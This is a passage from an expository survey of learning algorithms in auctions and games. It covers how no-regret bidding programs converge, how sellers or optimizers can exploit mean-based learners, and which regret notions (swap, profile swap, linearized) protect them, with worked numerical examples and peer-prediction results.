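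Kolumbus and Nisan model the users' choices as a separate game in which each user chooses what value to enter. In its equilibria, one user enters the highest possible value and the other enters anything less than about twice the first user's true value. The second user always loses, so they have no reason to prefer one value in that range to another. Since the seller's revenue is about half of the value the second user enters, the equilibria do not determine what the seller will earn.

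The problem also arises outside auctions and without ties. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) showed that a user can gain by giving their agent false instructions even when one action is strictly dominant. The game below has the same structure as their example, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
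| Bottom | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Bottom is strictly dominant for the row player, and the column player's best response to it is Left. No-regret programs with honest instructions therefore end up at Bottom and Left, where each user earns 2. Now suppose the row user tells their program that Top and Left pays the row player 5 instead of 1. By the reported payoffs, Top is better against Left and Bottom is better against Right, so the two programs cannot settle on a single pair of actions. In the long run, the row program plays Top half the time and the column program plays Right three quarters of the time. At the true payoffs, the row user then averages 3 and the column user 2.5.

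Strict dominance doesn't rule out this manipulation, because the false instruction changes what the other program learns to do. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that a player with a dominant strategy can gain this way whenever committing to an action before the other player responds would lead to a different outcome from the honest equilibrium. The result requires that users can misstate enough of their payoffs.

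Users may also end up worse off when they all give their programs false instructions. Suppose two firms each have a production cost of 0.5 per unit, and the market price is 1 minus their total output. If both enter their true cost, each firm's program learns to produce 1/6, and each firm earns about 0.028. If one firm enters a cost of 0.375 instead, its program produces more, the other program produces less, and the first firm's profit rises to about 0.031. But if both firms choose their instructions strategically, each enters a cost of 0.4 and earns 0.02.

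### First-price auctions

Bidding one's true value in a first-price auction leaves no profit. Yet Kolumbus and Nisan found that people who bid through learning programs have more reason to report their true values to those programs in a first-price auction than in a second-price auction. They proved that if two mean-based, no-regret programs settle on stable long-run bid frequencies in a first-price auction, the one with the higher reported value almost always wins and pays about w, the lower reported value.

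The low bidder doesn't get stuck in this auction because the high bidder gains by lowering its bid. If the high bidder pays 0.80 while its rival bids 0.20, it would earn more by bidding 0.21. As the high bidder lowers its bid, the rival starts to win some auctions and learns to bid higher. This continues until the price is close to 0.50.

The proof considers the lowest bid that each bidder still uses. If these two bids are equal and well below w, either bidder would gain by bidding one cent more. If they differ, the lower one always loses. A bid closer to w would sometimes win at a profit, so it weakly dominates the losing bid against the rival's remaining bids. A mean-based learner therefore eventually abandons the losing bid.

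For the users, this works like a second-price auction because the price depends on the value the other user entered. An advertiser with value 0.4 who enters 1 against a rival's 0.5 would win at about 0.5 and lose 0.1 each time. Users therefore do best by entering their true values, apart from small differences due to bid increments and learning time.

The theorem assumes that the frequencies settle, and later papers examined whether they do. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, found that convergence depends on how many bidders share the highest value. With three or more, mean-based bidders play a Nash equilibrium in almost every round in the long run, and their strategies converge to it. With two, they still play an equilibrium in almost every round, but their strategies may never stop changing. Different runs of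 the same algorithm can also reach different equilibria, with prices one bid increment apart.

When one bidder values the item most, bidders may not converge to a Nash equilibrium. In Deng and colleagues' example, the values are 10, 7 and 7, and each bidder picks whichever bid has done best so far. The first bidder always bids 7 and earns 3. The other two always lose, so all their bids tie at zero and they can cycle through bids of 6 and 1, then 1 and 6, then 1 and 1. When both bid 1, the first bidder could win with a bid of 2 and earn 8. But they both bid 1 in only a third of the rounds, so always bidding 2 would earn about 2.7 on average, which is less than 3. Play therefore never settles on an equilibrium, though the seller receives 7 in every round.

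*Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin, 2026) proves a revenue guarantee without assuming convergence. It studies online gradient ascent, a learning method that shifts a bidder's bid probabilities toward higher expected payoff and then adjusts them to keep them valid probabilities. If the two bidders with the highest values use this method and nobody overbids, then eventually average revenue is at least the second-highest value minus two bid increments, and average welfare is within two increments of the highest value. The remaining bidders can otherwise behave in any way.

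Online gradient ascent is not mean-based, and in some games it does not even eliminate strictly dominated actions. Ahunbay and colleagues therefore construct a function of the bidders' strategies that tends to rise whenever the highest-value bidder uses its lowest bid. Since the function cannot rise forever, that bid must become rare. They repeat the argument for the next-lowest bid, and so on until only bids close to the second-highest value remain.

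For bidders with no swap regret, the number of rounds before revenue becomes competitive also depends on the algorithm they use. The previous section gave a bound on the order of k⁵/ε² rounds for bids in multiples of 1/k. According to Ipsen and Skoulakis, the bound falls to roughly k²n/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, if all n bidders use a specialized algorithm with much lower swap regret.

### Two advertising slots

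Honest instructions can stop being best when a first-price auction sells more than one slot. Kolumbus and Nisan studied an auction with two bidders and two slots, where the top slot gets twice as many clicks as the bottom. The higher bidder gets the top slot, and each bidder pays their own bid for every click. Suppose both users value the top slot at 1 and the bottom slot at 0.5.

In the simulations, the programs' bids repeatedly rose together and then collapsed. While the rival's bid is below 0.5, a program does best by bidding slightly more and taking the top slot. Once the rival bids more than 0.5, the top slot would bring a profit of less than 0.5, so the program does better by bidding zero and taking the bottom slot for free. The rival can then win the top slot cheaply, and the bids start rising again from near zero.

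The two slots are worth 1.5 in total. In the Nash equilibrium, both bidders randomize and the auctioneer receives 33% of this value. When the learning programs bid with honest instructions, the auctioneer receives 31%, because their bids move together instead of varying independently.

Strategic instructions reduce the auctioneer's share to 11%. One user enters a very high value, and the other's best response is to enter about 0.54, although both true values are 1. The first user then earns about 0.83 per auction and the second about 0.5. Each user would rather be the one who exaggerates, but if both enter high values, both lose money. Kolumbus and Nisan based these figures on a formula that closely matched their simulations, but they did not prove that multiplicative weights must produce the pattern of bids the formula describes.

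### Values that change every round

The earlier paper *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) reached the opposite conclusion about second-price auctions, proving that mean-based bidders learn to bid their values with high probability. In its model, each bidder draws a new value every round and learns a separate response to each possible value. All bidders first bid at random during a long exploration phase.

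During exploration, rivals bid at every level, so bidding one's value regularly earns more than any other bid. If a bidder's value is 0.7, a bid of 0.7 earns more than a bid of 0.5 when the highest rival bid is 0.6. The truthful bid therefore builds up a lead in earnings, and mean-based bidders choose it when exploration ends. Because their values still change from round to round, their truthful bids do too, so each bidder continues to face rival bids at every level and the lead keeps growing.

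With two bidders and ten equally likely values, the proof's formula requires about 7.7 million rounds of random bidding to bring one source of error below 1%. Feng and colleagues' simulations converged much faster than the theory predicted. Feng and colleagues also proved similar results for a several-slot version of the second-price auction, and for first-price auctions with two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed. In the first-price case, each bidder learns to bid half their value, as in the standard equilibrium.

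Kolumbus and Nisan attribute the difference from their own result to the exploration phase. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* attributes it to the changing values, which seems the better explanation of why truthful bidding lasts. Exploration can help when values are fixed, since the high bidder's random bids give the low bidder a chance to learn. But it gives the truthful bid only a fixed lead, because all the low bidder's bids earn the same once the high bidder always wins. A mean-based learner must avoid an action only if it trails another by more than a margin that, for standard algorithms, grows with the number of rounds. A fixed lead eventually falls below this margin, but when values keep changing, the lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds and stays above it.

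The changes must also be large enough to affect who wins. If one advertiser's value always fell between 0.6 and 1 and the other's between 0 and 0.5, the second advertiser would still lose every round and face the same ties. Feng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every possible value has some chance of being the highest among a bidder's rivals.

In practice, an advertiser's value may stay the same for a day or a week while the platform runs several auctions a second, which is closer to Kolumbus and Nisan's model. But they note that real auctions often have many participants whose values vary, so revenue should fall less than in their two-bidder simulations.

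### Restoring the incentive with random prices

Switching to another deterministic truthful auction would not solve the problem. In any such auction for one item, the rival's bid sets a threshold, and a bidder who bids at least the threshold wins and pays it. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* proved that in these auctions, the runner-up keeps bidding below its value if both bidders use multiplicative weights with similar step sizes.

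The result changes if the runner-up learns much faster than the winner. A winner with step size η takes on the order of 1/η rounds to give up its losing bids. In that time, the runner-up's truthful bid can build a lead over its other bids that is also on the order of 1/η. If the runner-up uses the same step size, the lead times η is a constant, so the odds in favour of truthful bidding stay bounded however long the auction runs. If its step size is many times larger, the same lead makes truthful bidding almost certain. An auctioneer cannot count on this, because the faster learner may be the bidder with the higher value.

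Randomized auctions can help whatever the step sizes. The paper gives an example called the staircase auction, which picks one of the two bidders by a coin toss and gives them the item with probability equal to their bid. The payments that make this auction truthful are the same, on average, as those from a random price. The auctioneer draws a price between 0 and 1 and sells to the chosen bidder at that price if their bid is at least as high. For a bidder with value v who bids b, the expected profit is

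vb/2 − b²/4 = v²/4 − (v − b)²/4.

Any bid other than v therefore lowers expected profit, whatever the rival does. The loss is proportional to the squared error, as with the Brier score. The auctioneer doesn't need to know anyone's value, unlike the mediator in the previous section who paid bonuses for a chosen action.

An auctioneer can get most of the benefit by using the staircase auction only occasionally. Suppose the values are 1 and 0.5, and a random 1% of rounds use the staircase auction while the rest use the second-price auction. The low bidder then loses a little, on average, whenever it bids below 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, after 100,000 rounds it is about 500 times less likely to bid 0 than 0.5. Bids close to 0.5 take much longer to disappear, but they have little effect on the price. Once both bidders are truthful, average revenue is about 0.498 per round, compared with 0.27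 when the programs bid in second-price auctions alone.

The paper proved that mean-based no-regret bidders converge to truthful bidding in any auction where the truthful bid is strictly best against every rival bid. The convergence is last-iterate, meaning it applies to the strategies in use at the end and not only to their averages. Users also can gain almost nothing by giving their programs false instructions. If the advertiser with value 0.4 enters 1 as its value, the rival program still learns to bid 0.5, and the advertiser pays too much.

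This also changes which auction earns the seller the most. Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that, under standard assumptions about values, a second-price auction with a suitable minimum price maximizes revenue from fully rational bidders. With learning bidders, the randomized auctions can get arbitrarily close to that revenue in the long run, but the second-price auction can't always do so. With two learning bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, it falls short by a fixed amount at essentially any minimum price.

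Over a limited number of rounds, the auctioneer has to balance the revenue lost to random sales against the speed of learning. The paper measures auctioneer regret, the total shortfall in revenue compared with a second-price auction with truthful bids. Suppose a fraction q of the T rounds use the staircase auction. Bidders with a typical step size of about 1/√T need on the order of √T/q rounds to learn, and the random sales lose revenue on the order of qT over all T rounds. The losses from slow learning and from random sales balance when q is about 1/T^(1/4), which makes the regret of order T^(3/4). No truthful auction that stays the same throughout can achieve a lower order.

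Changing the auction once reduces the shortfall to order √T. The auctioneer uses the staircase auction until the bidders have had time to learn, then switches to the second-price auction. The low bidder's possible bids then earn equal payoffs again, but the truthful bid keeps its earlier lead until the end of the planned period. For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and √T is 1,000, ignoring constant factors. The auctioneer must fix the switching time in advance, because bidders might otherwise bid dishonestly to influence it. No schedule can do better than order √T, even one designed using the bidders' values, because the bidders need about that many rounds to move away from their initial bids.

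These constant factors can be large, and the bound for the staircase schedule also grows with the square of the number of bid levels. With bids in cents, the bound is roughly 10,000 times √T, which is less than T only after about 100 million rounds, so the guarantee is more relevant to very frequent advertising auctions than to occasional sales.

### Bidders with budgets

The results so far assume that bidders can afford every auction they want to win. Even a fully rational bidder with a budget may need to bid below their value. Suppose an advertiser values each slot at 1 and can spend 0.25 per auction on average. The highest rival bid is 0.2 in half the auctions and 0.8 in the other half. Bidding 1 every time uses up the budget halfway through and earns 0.25 per auction over the whole period. Bidding 0.5 wins only the cheap slots, stays within budget and earns 0.4.

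Bidding programs often handle this by pacing, which means multiplying each value by a common factor, here 0.5, and adjusting the factor over time. In *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026) studied second-price auctions where every bidder paces, either to stay within a budget or to meet a target return on spending. They proved that no efficient method can guarantee all bidders low regret while keeping them close to their limits, even if the platform coordinates the bidders' factors. The proof assumes that a class of problems that includes computing Nash equilibria has no efficient randomized algorithm.

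The proof first shows that large swings in a bidder's multiplier cause high regret, so if every bidder had low regret, the multipliers would stay fairly steady. But steady multipliers would reveal a pacing equilibrium, in which each bidder's fixed multiplier is a best response to the others', and computing one is as hard as the problems in that class.

The theorem concerns worst cases in large markets, but Yang and colleagues also simulated a market with only three bidders. Under two widely used families of pacing algorithms, the multipliers cycled and every bidder's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions. Some collective guarantees still hold. Gaitonde and colleagues had earlier shown that if all bidders use gradient-based pacing, together they achieve at least half of the best possible liquid welfare, which counts each bidder's value only up to their budget.

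## Proofs that a rule-setter can exploit a learner

Learning bidders can cost a seller money when the terms of sale stay the same, but a seller who knows how they learn can profit by changing the terms over time. Suppose a buyer values an item at 0.5 and has 1,000 chances to buy one. In each round, the buyer's program chooses to buy or pass, and only then learns the price. The seller gives the item away for the first 500 rounds and charges 1 for the last 500.

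Buying earns 0.5 a round until its cumulative payoff reaches 250, then loses 0.5 a round, so the cumulative payoff falls to zero only in the last round. Passing always earns zero, so a mean-based learner keeps buying almost to the end and pays about 500 in total for items worth about 500. It has no regret, because always passing would also have earned nothing.

If the seller knows that the value is always 0.5, this schedule is no better than a constant price just below 0.5, which would also bring in almost 500. The schedule can beat every constant price when the buyer's value changes from round to round and the seller cannot observe it.

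### Taking the buyer's full value

In an example from Braverman and colleagues, the buyer's value is 0.25 in half of the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. A constant price of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 earns the seller an average of 0.25 a round, and no other constant price earns more. The buyer runs a separate mean-based learner for each value, and the seller again gives the item away for the first half of the rounds and then charges 1. The last three columns of the table are averages over the rounds in which the buyer has that value.

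| Value | Keeps buying until | Value received | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | two-thirds of the way through | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.5 | the end | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | the end | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When its value is 0.25, the learner gains 0.25 in each free round and loses 0.75 in each expensive one, so each expensive round cancels the gains from three earlier free rounds. The seller earns 0.33 a round overall, a third more than it would earn from the best constant price.

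The buyer still makes a profit when its value is 1. To capture that profit too, Braverman and colleagues have the seller offer several options, each free at first and expensive later, timed so that the buyer takes the item in every round, whatever its value, and ends with almost no profit. They prove that for any ε above zero, a seller can earn at least a fraction 1 − ε of the item's total value from any mean-based buyer, apart from an error that becomes negligible as the number of rounds grows. In the example, that is almost 0.5 a round, or almost twice the revenue from the best constant price. The seller can set the whole schedule in advance without knowing the distribution of the buyer's values.

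Braverman and colleagues argue that a buyer who keeps paying 1 for something worth 0.5 is not necessarily foolish, because the buyer cannot know whether the expensive rounds are a lasting change or an anomaly. They consider this selling scheme unnatural but point out that search engines rarely publish how they set minimum prices. Even the only bidder for a keyword may therefore face a price that depends on its past bids.

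In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) extended the theorem to any number of mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution. With several buyers, the seller must also find out who values the item most in each round. Their scheme does this by running second-price auctions in long phases. In the first half of each phase, the auctions are ordinary, so the bid intended for each value builds up a large profit for the buyer. In the second half, the seller adds surcharges that take this profit back. The buyers then move to a new set of bids and the process repeats.

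Cai and colleagues also show that if buyers have no regret, no seller can earn more than the buyers' total value, because such buyers do not lose money in the long run. But they are not guaranteed a profit.

### What protects the buyer

In the three-value example, the learner for a value of 0.5 makes no profit, even though the learner for 0.25 stopped buying much earlier. If the buyer had copied its 0.25 behaviour when its value was 0.5, it would have gained 0.5 in half of those rounds and lost 0.5 in a sixth of them, for an average profit of about 0.17. Braverman and colleagues use this observation to build a safer no-regret algorithm. For each value, the algorithm includes imitating the learners for lower values among its options, so it also has no regret relative to imitating them.

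A buyer with this property gains almost nothing, over the whole run, by acting as if its value were lower. The average purchases and payments therefore nearly satisfy the constraints that define a truthful mechanism, so the seller cannot earn more than the best constant price would, up to a vanishing error. If several buyers all use the algorithm, the limit is instead the revenue of Myerson's optimal auction.

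A simpler precaution is never to bid above one's value. This is safe for the buyer in a first-price auction, and it prevents the seller from taking everything. But a mean-based buyer can still pay more than it would under the best constant price. Suppose the seller runs a first-price auction with a minimum bid of 0.5 for the first third of the rounds and 0.25 afterwards. A buyer with value 1 earns 0.5 a round by bidding 0.5. Bidding 0.25 earns 0.75 a round, but only after the minimum falls, so the cumulative payoff from that bid catches up only in the last round. The buyer therefore keeps bidding 0.5 long after a bid of 0.25 would win.

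With the same three values as before, this seller earns about 0.29 a round, compared with 0.25 from a constant price and 0.33 from the free-then-expensive schedule. A buyer with value 0.5 gets an item in every round and pays 0.33 on average, while a buyer with value 1 pays 0.5 for the same thing. A truthful auction could not charge these two prices, because the buyer with value 1 would claim a value of 0.5.

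Braverman and colleagues proved that a first-price auction with a falling minimum bid is the seller's best scheme against a single mean-based buyer who never bids above their value. In one family of examples with values up to H, the best constant price earns 1, this scheme earns on the order of ln ln H, and the buyer's average value is about ln H. If H is a million, ln ln H is about 2.6 and ln H is about 14. Cai and colleagues found that with several buyers, using the same falling minimum for all of them is not always optimal.

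### Changing what the learner measures

The safer algorithm learns slowly. Cai, Luo and colleagues report in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) that its regret over T rounds is on the order of T^(7/8) when values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 180,000 after a million rounds, compared with about 1,000 for algorithms with regret of order √T. Earlier, Rachitesh Kumar, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan found that online gradient ascent gives a buyer in first-price auctions both √T regret and protection from the seller, if the buyer represents its strategy as the share of its values that receives each bid.

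As a simplified example, suppose the buyer's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it buys whenever its value is above 0.2, which happens in 80% of rounds. If the seller charges 0.4, its average revenue is 0.32 per round. Against a buyer who bought only when the item was worth the price, the best constant price would be 0.5, which would earn 0.25 per round. The first buyer still makes an average profit of 0.16 per round, because its gains at values above 0.4 outweigh its losses at values between 0.2 and 0.4.

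Gradient ascent responds to the marginal purchase, which here is at a value of 0.2 and loses 0.2. It therefore starts buying less often, even though buying is profitable on average. More generally, if the buyer buys in a share q of rounds at price h, the marginal value is 1 − q, and

revenue = q(1 − q) + q(h − (1 − q)).

The first term is what the seller would earn by charging a constant price of 1 − q to a buyer who purchased at the same values, and it is never more than 0.25. The second term is the share of rounds in which the buyer purchases times the loss on the marginal purchase. Summed over all rounds, the second terms equal the buyer's linearized regret relative to never buying, a version of regret that values the whole strategy at its current marginal payoff. If linearized regret is small, the seller can earn barely more than by charging the best constant price.

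Cai and colleagues proved that low linearized regret against always bidding zero protects a single buyer in first-price auctions, but low ordinary regret does not. In one of their examples, the buyer does better than any fixed strategy would have, and the seller still earns a fixed amount more per round than the best constant price would have brought in.

Zhao (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion for any number of bidders in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*. Any no-regret algorithm is safe if it receives these marginal payoffs. This includes multiplicative weights, which is exploitable when it runs separately for each value. The seller may change the auction in every round, as long as higher bids never reduce the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing. If every bidder learns this way, the seller's long-run average revenue is at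 most that of Myerson's auction.

### Commitment and the Stackelberg value

Learners can be exploited in many games besides auctions. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied repeated games between a learner and an optimizer, a player who plans ahead against the learner's algorithm. The Stackelberg value is the most the optimizer could earn in a single round by publicly committing to a mixture of actions, to which the learner then best responds. Under mild assumptions about the game, an optimizer can earn almost this much per round against any no-regret learner by playing that mixture every time. The Stackelberg value is at least as high as the optimizer's payoff in a Nash equilibrium, and often higher.

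An optimizer can gain more than this against a mean-based learner. The game below is a version of Deng and colleagues' example, with the optimizer's payoff first in each cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the optimizer commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle. The optimizer earns at most zero from any mixture to which Right is a best response, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

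Now suppose the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first half, the learner's cumulative payoffs are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right, so it plays Left. Left loses its lead about 50 rounds after the optimizer switches to Bottom. Middle is about 450 behind Right by then and catches up only in the last round, so the learner plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds. The optimizer earns 2 in each of those rounds, which averages about 0.9 a round over the whole game.

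The learner ends with about zero, which is also the most that any fixed action would have earned, so it has no regret. But it would have gained 450 by playing Middle every time it played Right. A no-swap-regret learner would not miss this gain. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that such a learner evaluates each action using the rounds in which it played that action. When it starts playing Right, the optimizer plays Bottom in all the new rounds, so Middle soon looks better. The first 500 rounds, which would make Middle look worse, are not part of this comparison.

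The general proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. If the learner has no swap regret, each action it uses often must be nearly a best response to the optimizer's average behaviour in the rounds where it is used. The optimizer's average payoff in those rounds therefore cannot be much above the Stackelberg value, and neither can its average over the whole game. Deng and colleagues also show that ordinary no-regret learning gives the same limit if the learner has only two actions, because it then implies low swap regret.

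Ordinary no-regret learning is also enough to limit exploitation in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) notes that in the zero-sum case, the optimizer's total gain above the value of the game is at most the learner's regret.

Low swap regret may not protect a learner until after many rounds. In an example from Hartline, the optimizer gains 1 whenever the learner makes a mistake that lowers the learner's own payoff by only ε. A learner with average swap regret r can make this mistake in up to a fraction r/ε of rounds. If ε = 0.001 and average swap regret after T rounds is 1/√T, the bound on the optimizer's extra payoff per round stays at or above 1 for the first million rounds and is still 0.1 after 100 million.

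### Choosing a learner without knowing the opponent

A user who picks a learning algorithm may not know the payoffs of the other player, the optimizer. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares algorithms across all possible payoffs for the optimizer, who is assumed to play as well as possible against the chosen algorithm. One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if its user never earns less in the long run, and against some optimizer earns more by a fixed amount per round. In large classes of games, some algorithms dominate multiplicative weights and other forms of follow the regularized leader. No algorithm dominates a no-swap-regret algorithm.

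The proof describes each algorithm by its menu, the set of long-run frequencies of action pairs that an optimizer can produce by playing against it. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, and the menu of every other no-regret algorithm contains it. An optimizer therefore has no reason to prefer one no-swap-regret learner to another in the long run.

A larger menu can be better for the learner. The paper cites work on contracts in which both sides gain when the learner uses a manipulable algorithm, because some of the additional outcomes suit both. A learner who expects a particular opponent can start from the no-swap-regret menu and add outcomes it would like that opponent to choose.

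Buyers with changing private values need a stronger condition than ordinary swap regret, because their strategies assign an action to each value. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) identified one, profile swap regret, in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*. The average record of play can be split in different ways into episodes in which each player uses a fixed strategy. Each split gives an average amount the learner would gain by switching to a best response in every episode, and profile swap regret is the smallest such average over all splits. If it is near zero, play looks like a mixture of episodes in which the learner responded optimally, so the optimizer could have done about as well with a fixed strategy.

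In two-player games, including those with private values, a learner is provably safe from manipulation exactly when its average profile swap regret per round goes to zero. An efficient algorithm can keep the total over T rounds on the order of √T. But calculating profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard, so an auditor may be unable to check from the record alone whether a learner met this standard.

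Several learners can also be vulnerable together when each would be safe alone. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers on a marketplace whose owner knows their algorithms. Even if every seller has no swap regret, the owner may gain by varying its behaviour over time. The sellers' actions can become correlated through the shared history, allowing outcomes the owner could not reach with a fixed strategy. Collina and colleagues constructed algorithms that prevent this if all sellers use them, but the algorithms compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also proved, under a standard assumption about how hard it is to find Nash equilibria, that no efficient algorithms can both prevent manipulation and guarantee low regret in every game.

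A learner with a budget cannot guarantee low regret against every sequence, because it must decide whether to spend now or save without knowing which opportunities will come later. It can still protect itself from exploitation. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm that keeps the optimizer from earning more than a budgeted version of the Stackelberg value. The algorithm also has low regret when the optimizer's mixture of actions changes only a few times.

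Their companion paper, *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026), found that bidders in second-price auctions can use a much simpler pacing rule, which limits the optimizer's total extra gain to the order of T^(2/3) under a mild assumption about values. Simple rules can fail outside auctions. Fikioris and colleagues describe a game with three actions per player in which an optimizer earns 1/2 per round against gradient ascent, more than its Stackelberg value of 1/3.

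Finding the best way to exploit a learner can be computationally hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best possible exploitation of a mean-based learner. This holds even if the optimizer knows the learner's exact rule and payoffs. But it is a worst-case result about large games, and some exploits need no difficult calculation, such as a seller giving an item away and then charging for it.

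*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) constructs games in which an optimizer who does not know the learner's payoffs needs exponentially many rounds to find its Stackelberg strategy against a particular mean-based learner. To see how the learner would respond to a new strategy, the optimizer has to play it long enough to outweigh the learner's whole history. A no-swap-regret learner responds sooner, so the optimizer can find its Stackelberg strategy efficiently.

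### Mechanisms designed for a no-regret agent

A designer who wants to treat a learner fairly also needs to predict what it will do. Economic models with uncertainty usually assume a common prior, which means the designer and the participants start with the same probabilities. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) replaces this assumption with a limit on the agent's regret.

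In the main example, a drug company designs a clinical trial for each new drug, and a regulator sees the result and decides whether to approve the drug. The regulator wants to approve good drugs and reject bad ones, while the company wants every drug approved. Suppose both know that a third of drugs are good. If the trials reveal quality perfectly, the regulator approves a third of the drugs. The company does better with a trial that passes every good drug and half of the bad ones. A drug that passes is then equally likely to be good or bad, so the regulator is willing to approve it, and two-thirds of drugs reach the market.

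Without a common prior, the company forecasts each drug's quality from the record of earlier drugs. The forecasts are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the drugs given a 30% chance of being good turn out to be good. The company then designs the trial as if the forecast were the prior, but leaves a margin in case the regulator's choices are slightly off. If the trial passes 40% of bad drugs instead of 50%, about 56% of the drugs that pass are good, and the approval rate falls from 67% to 60%.

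The company's trials may depend on how past drugs turned out, but not on the regulator's past decisions. Camara and colleagues call such a mechanism nonresponsive. Because the regulator's decisions cannot influence future trials, its regret, calculated with past trials held fixed, measures what it could have gained by deciding differently.

The proof also needs a stronger regret condition, based on what Camara and colleagues call counterfactual internal regret. It requires the regulator to use its information consistently, whichever trials the company runs. Without it, a well-informed regulator could meet the usual regret conditions while using its extra knowledge after some trials and ignoring it after others, which might punish the company for a single early choice. Under some restrictions on the game, if counterfactual internal regret vanishes and the regulator knows no more than the company,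 the company does about as well in the long run as with the best single trial in hindsight. If the regulator has private information, the company's guarantee may be weaker by an amount that depends on how much that information could affect the company's payoff.

The seller at the start of this section also fixed its prices in advance, so nonresponsiveness would not have protected the buyer. The regulator knows the design of each trial before deciding, but the buyer's program had to choose without knowing the price. Each of the seller's offers was individually rational, since the buyer could pass and pay nothing. Each was also truthful in the usual sense, because anyone who knew the price would do best to buy exactly when the item was worth that price. Neither property protected the buyer's program, which compared only the cumulative payoffs of buying and passing.

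The program would have been safer if it could name a maximum price. With a maximum of 0.5, it would have won the free items and turned down the expensive ones, so the cumulative payoff of that option would have stayed at 250 while the cumulative payoff of naming 1 fell to zero. A mean-based program would therefore have stopped overpaying soon after the price rose.

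## Proofs about peer prediction with learning reporters

In peer prediction, reporters who are still experimenting give each other unreliable feedback. The main convergence theorem for this setting concerns the Correlated Agreement mechanism, which Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013 for tasks with two possible answers.

### Payments for correlated agreement

Alice and Bob label a stream of photos, 1 if they see a bird and 0 if they don't. Each has a private impression of the photo, called a signal, and then reports a label. As before, each gains a point if their label matches the other's label on the same photo and loses one if it matches the other's label on the previous photo.

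Suppose both see 1 with probability 0.4, both see 0 with probability 0.4, and each of the two possible disagreements has probability 0.1. The table shows Alice's average payment per photo.

| Alice's strategy | Bob is truthful | Bob flips every label | Bob always reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Flips every label | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Always reports 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Alice and Bob each use one strategy for every photo, Alice's expected payment is 0.3ab in all these cases and in every mixture of them. Here a is Alice's chance of being truthful when she sees 1, plus her chance of being truthful when she sees 0, minus 1, and b is the same quantity for Bob. This quantity is 1 for truth-telling, −1 for flipping and 0 for any strategy in which the label doesn't depend on the signal.

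Alice does best by telling the truth if b is positive and by flipping if b is negative. If b is zero, all her strategies earn the same. In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng and colleagues find three types of equilibrium, in which both people tell the truth, both flip, or both ignore their signals. Truth-telling and flipping are strict equilibria, but ignoring the signal is not. This improves on Miller and colleagues' scheme for product reviews, where calling everything good was a strict equilibrium. Under Correlated Agreement, Alice has a reason to be truthful if Bob's labels tend even slightly towards the truth.

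### Why no regret is not enough

If Alice and Bob both always report 1, neither has any regret, because after the first photo no other strategy would have earned more than zero.

Feng and colleagues proved that changing the payments cannot solve this problem. For any mechanism whose payments depend on a fixed number of recent reports, some pair of no-regret learners never converges to truth-telling or joint flipping. In the proof, each reporter ignores the real signals, makes up random ones with the same frequencies, and learns how best to report those. Alice's real signals carry no information about Bob's reports, because he bases them on signals he made up. Any strategy would therefore have earned her about as much applied to her real signals as to her made-up ones, so if she has no regret about the made-up signals, she has none about the real ones.

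This theorem requires regret to vanish only when the two learners face each other, while the usual definition of no-regret learning requires it against any opponent. The always-1 example also works under the usual definition if each reporter switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm as soon as the other reports a 0. Such pairs of reporters are as contrived as the scheduled bidders in Kolumbus and Nisan's first-price auction, but they show that low regret alone can't guarantee informative reports.

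The converse does hold for Correlated Agreement. If two learners converge to truth-telling or to joint flipping, their average regret goes to zero.

### How two learners come to agree

To get a positive result, Feng and colleagues assume more about how the learners choose. After each photo, Alice sees Bob's label and works out what each of four options would have earned: telling the truth, flipping, always reporting 1 and always reporting 0. She then chooses among them by a fixed rule that depends only on their cumulative payoffs. The rule must treat all four options alike, never favour an option over one with a higher total, and choose an option with probability close to 1 once its total is far enough ahead of the others.

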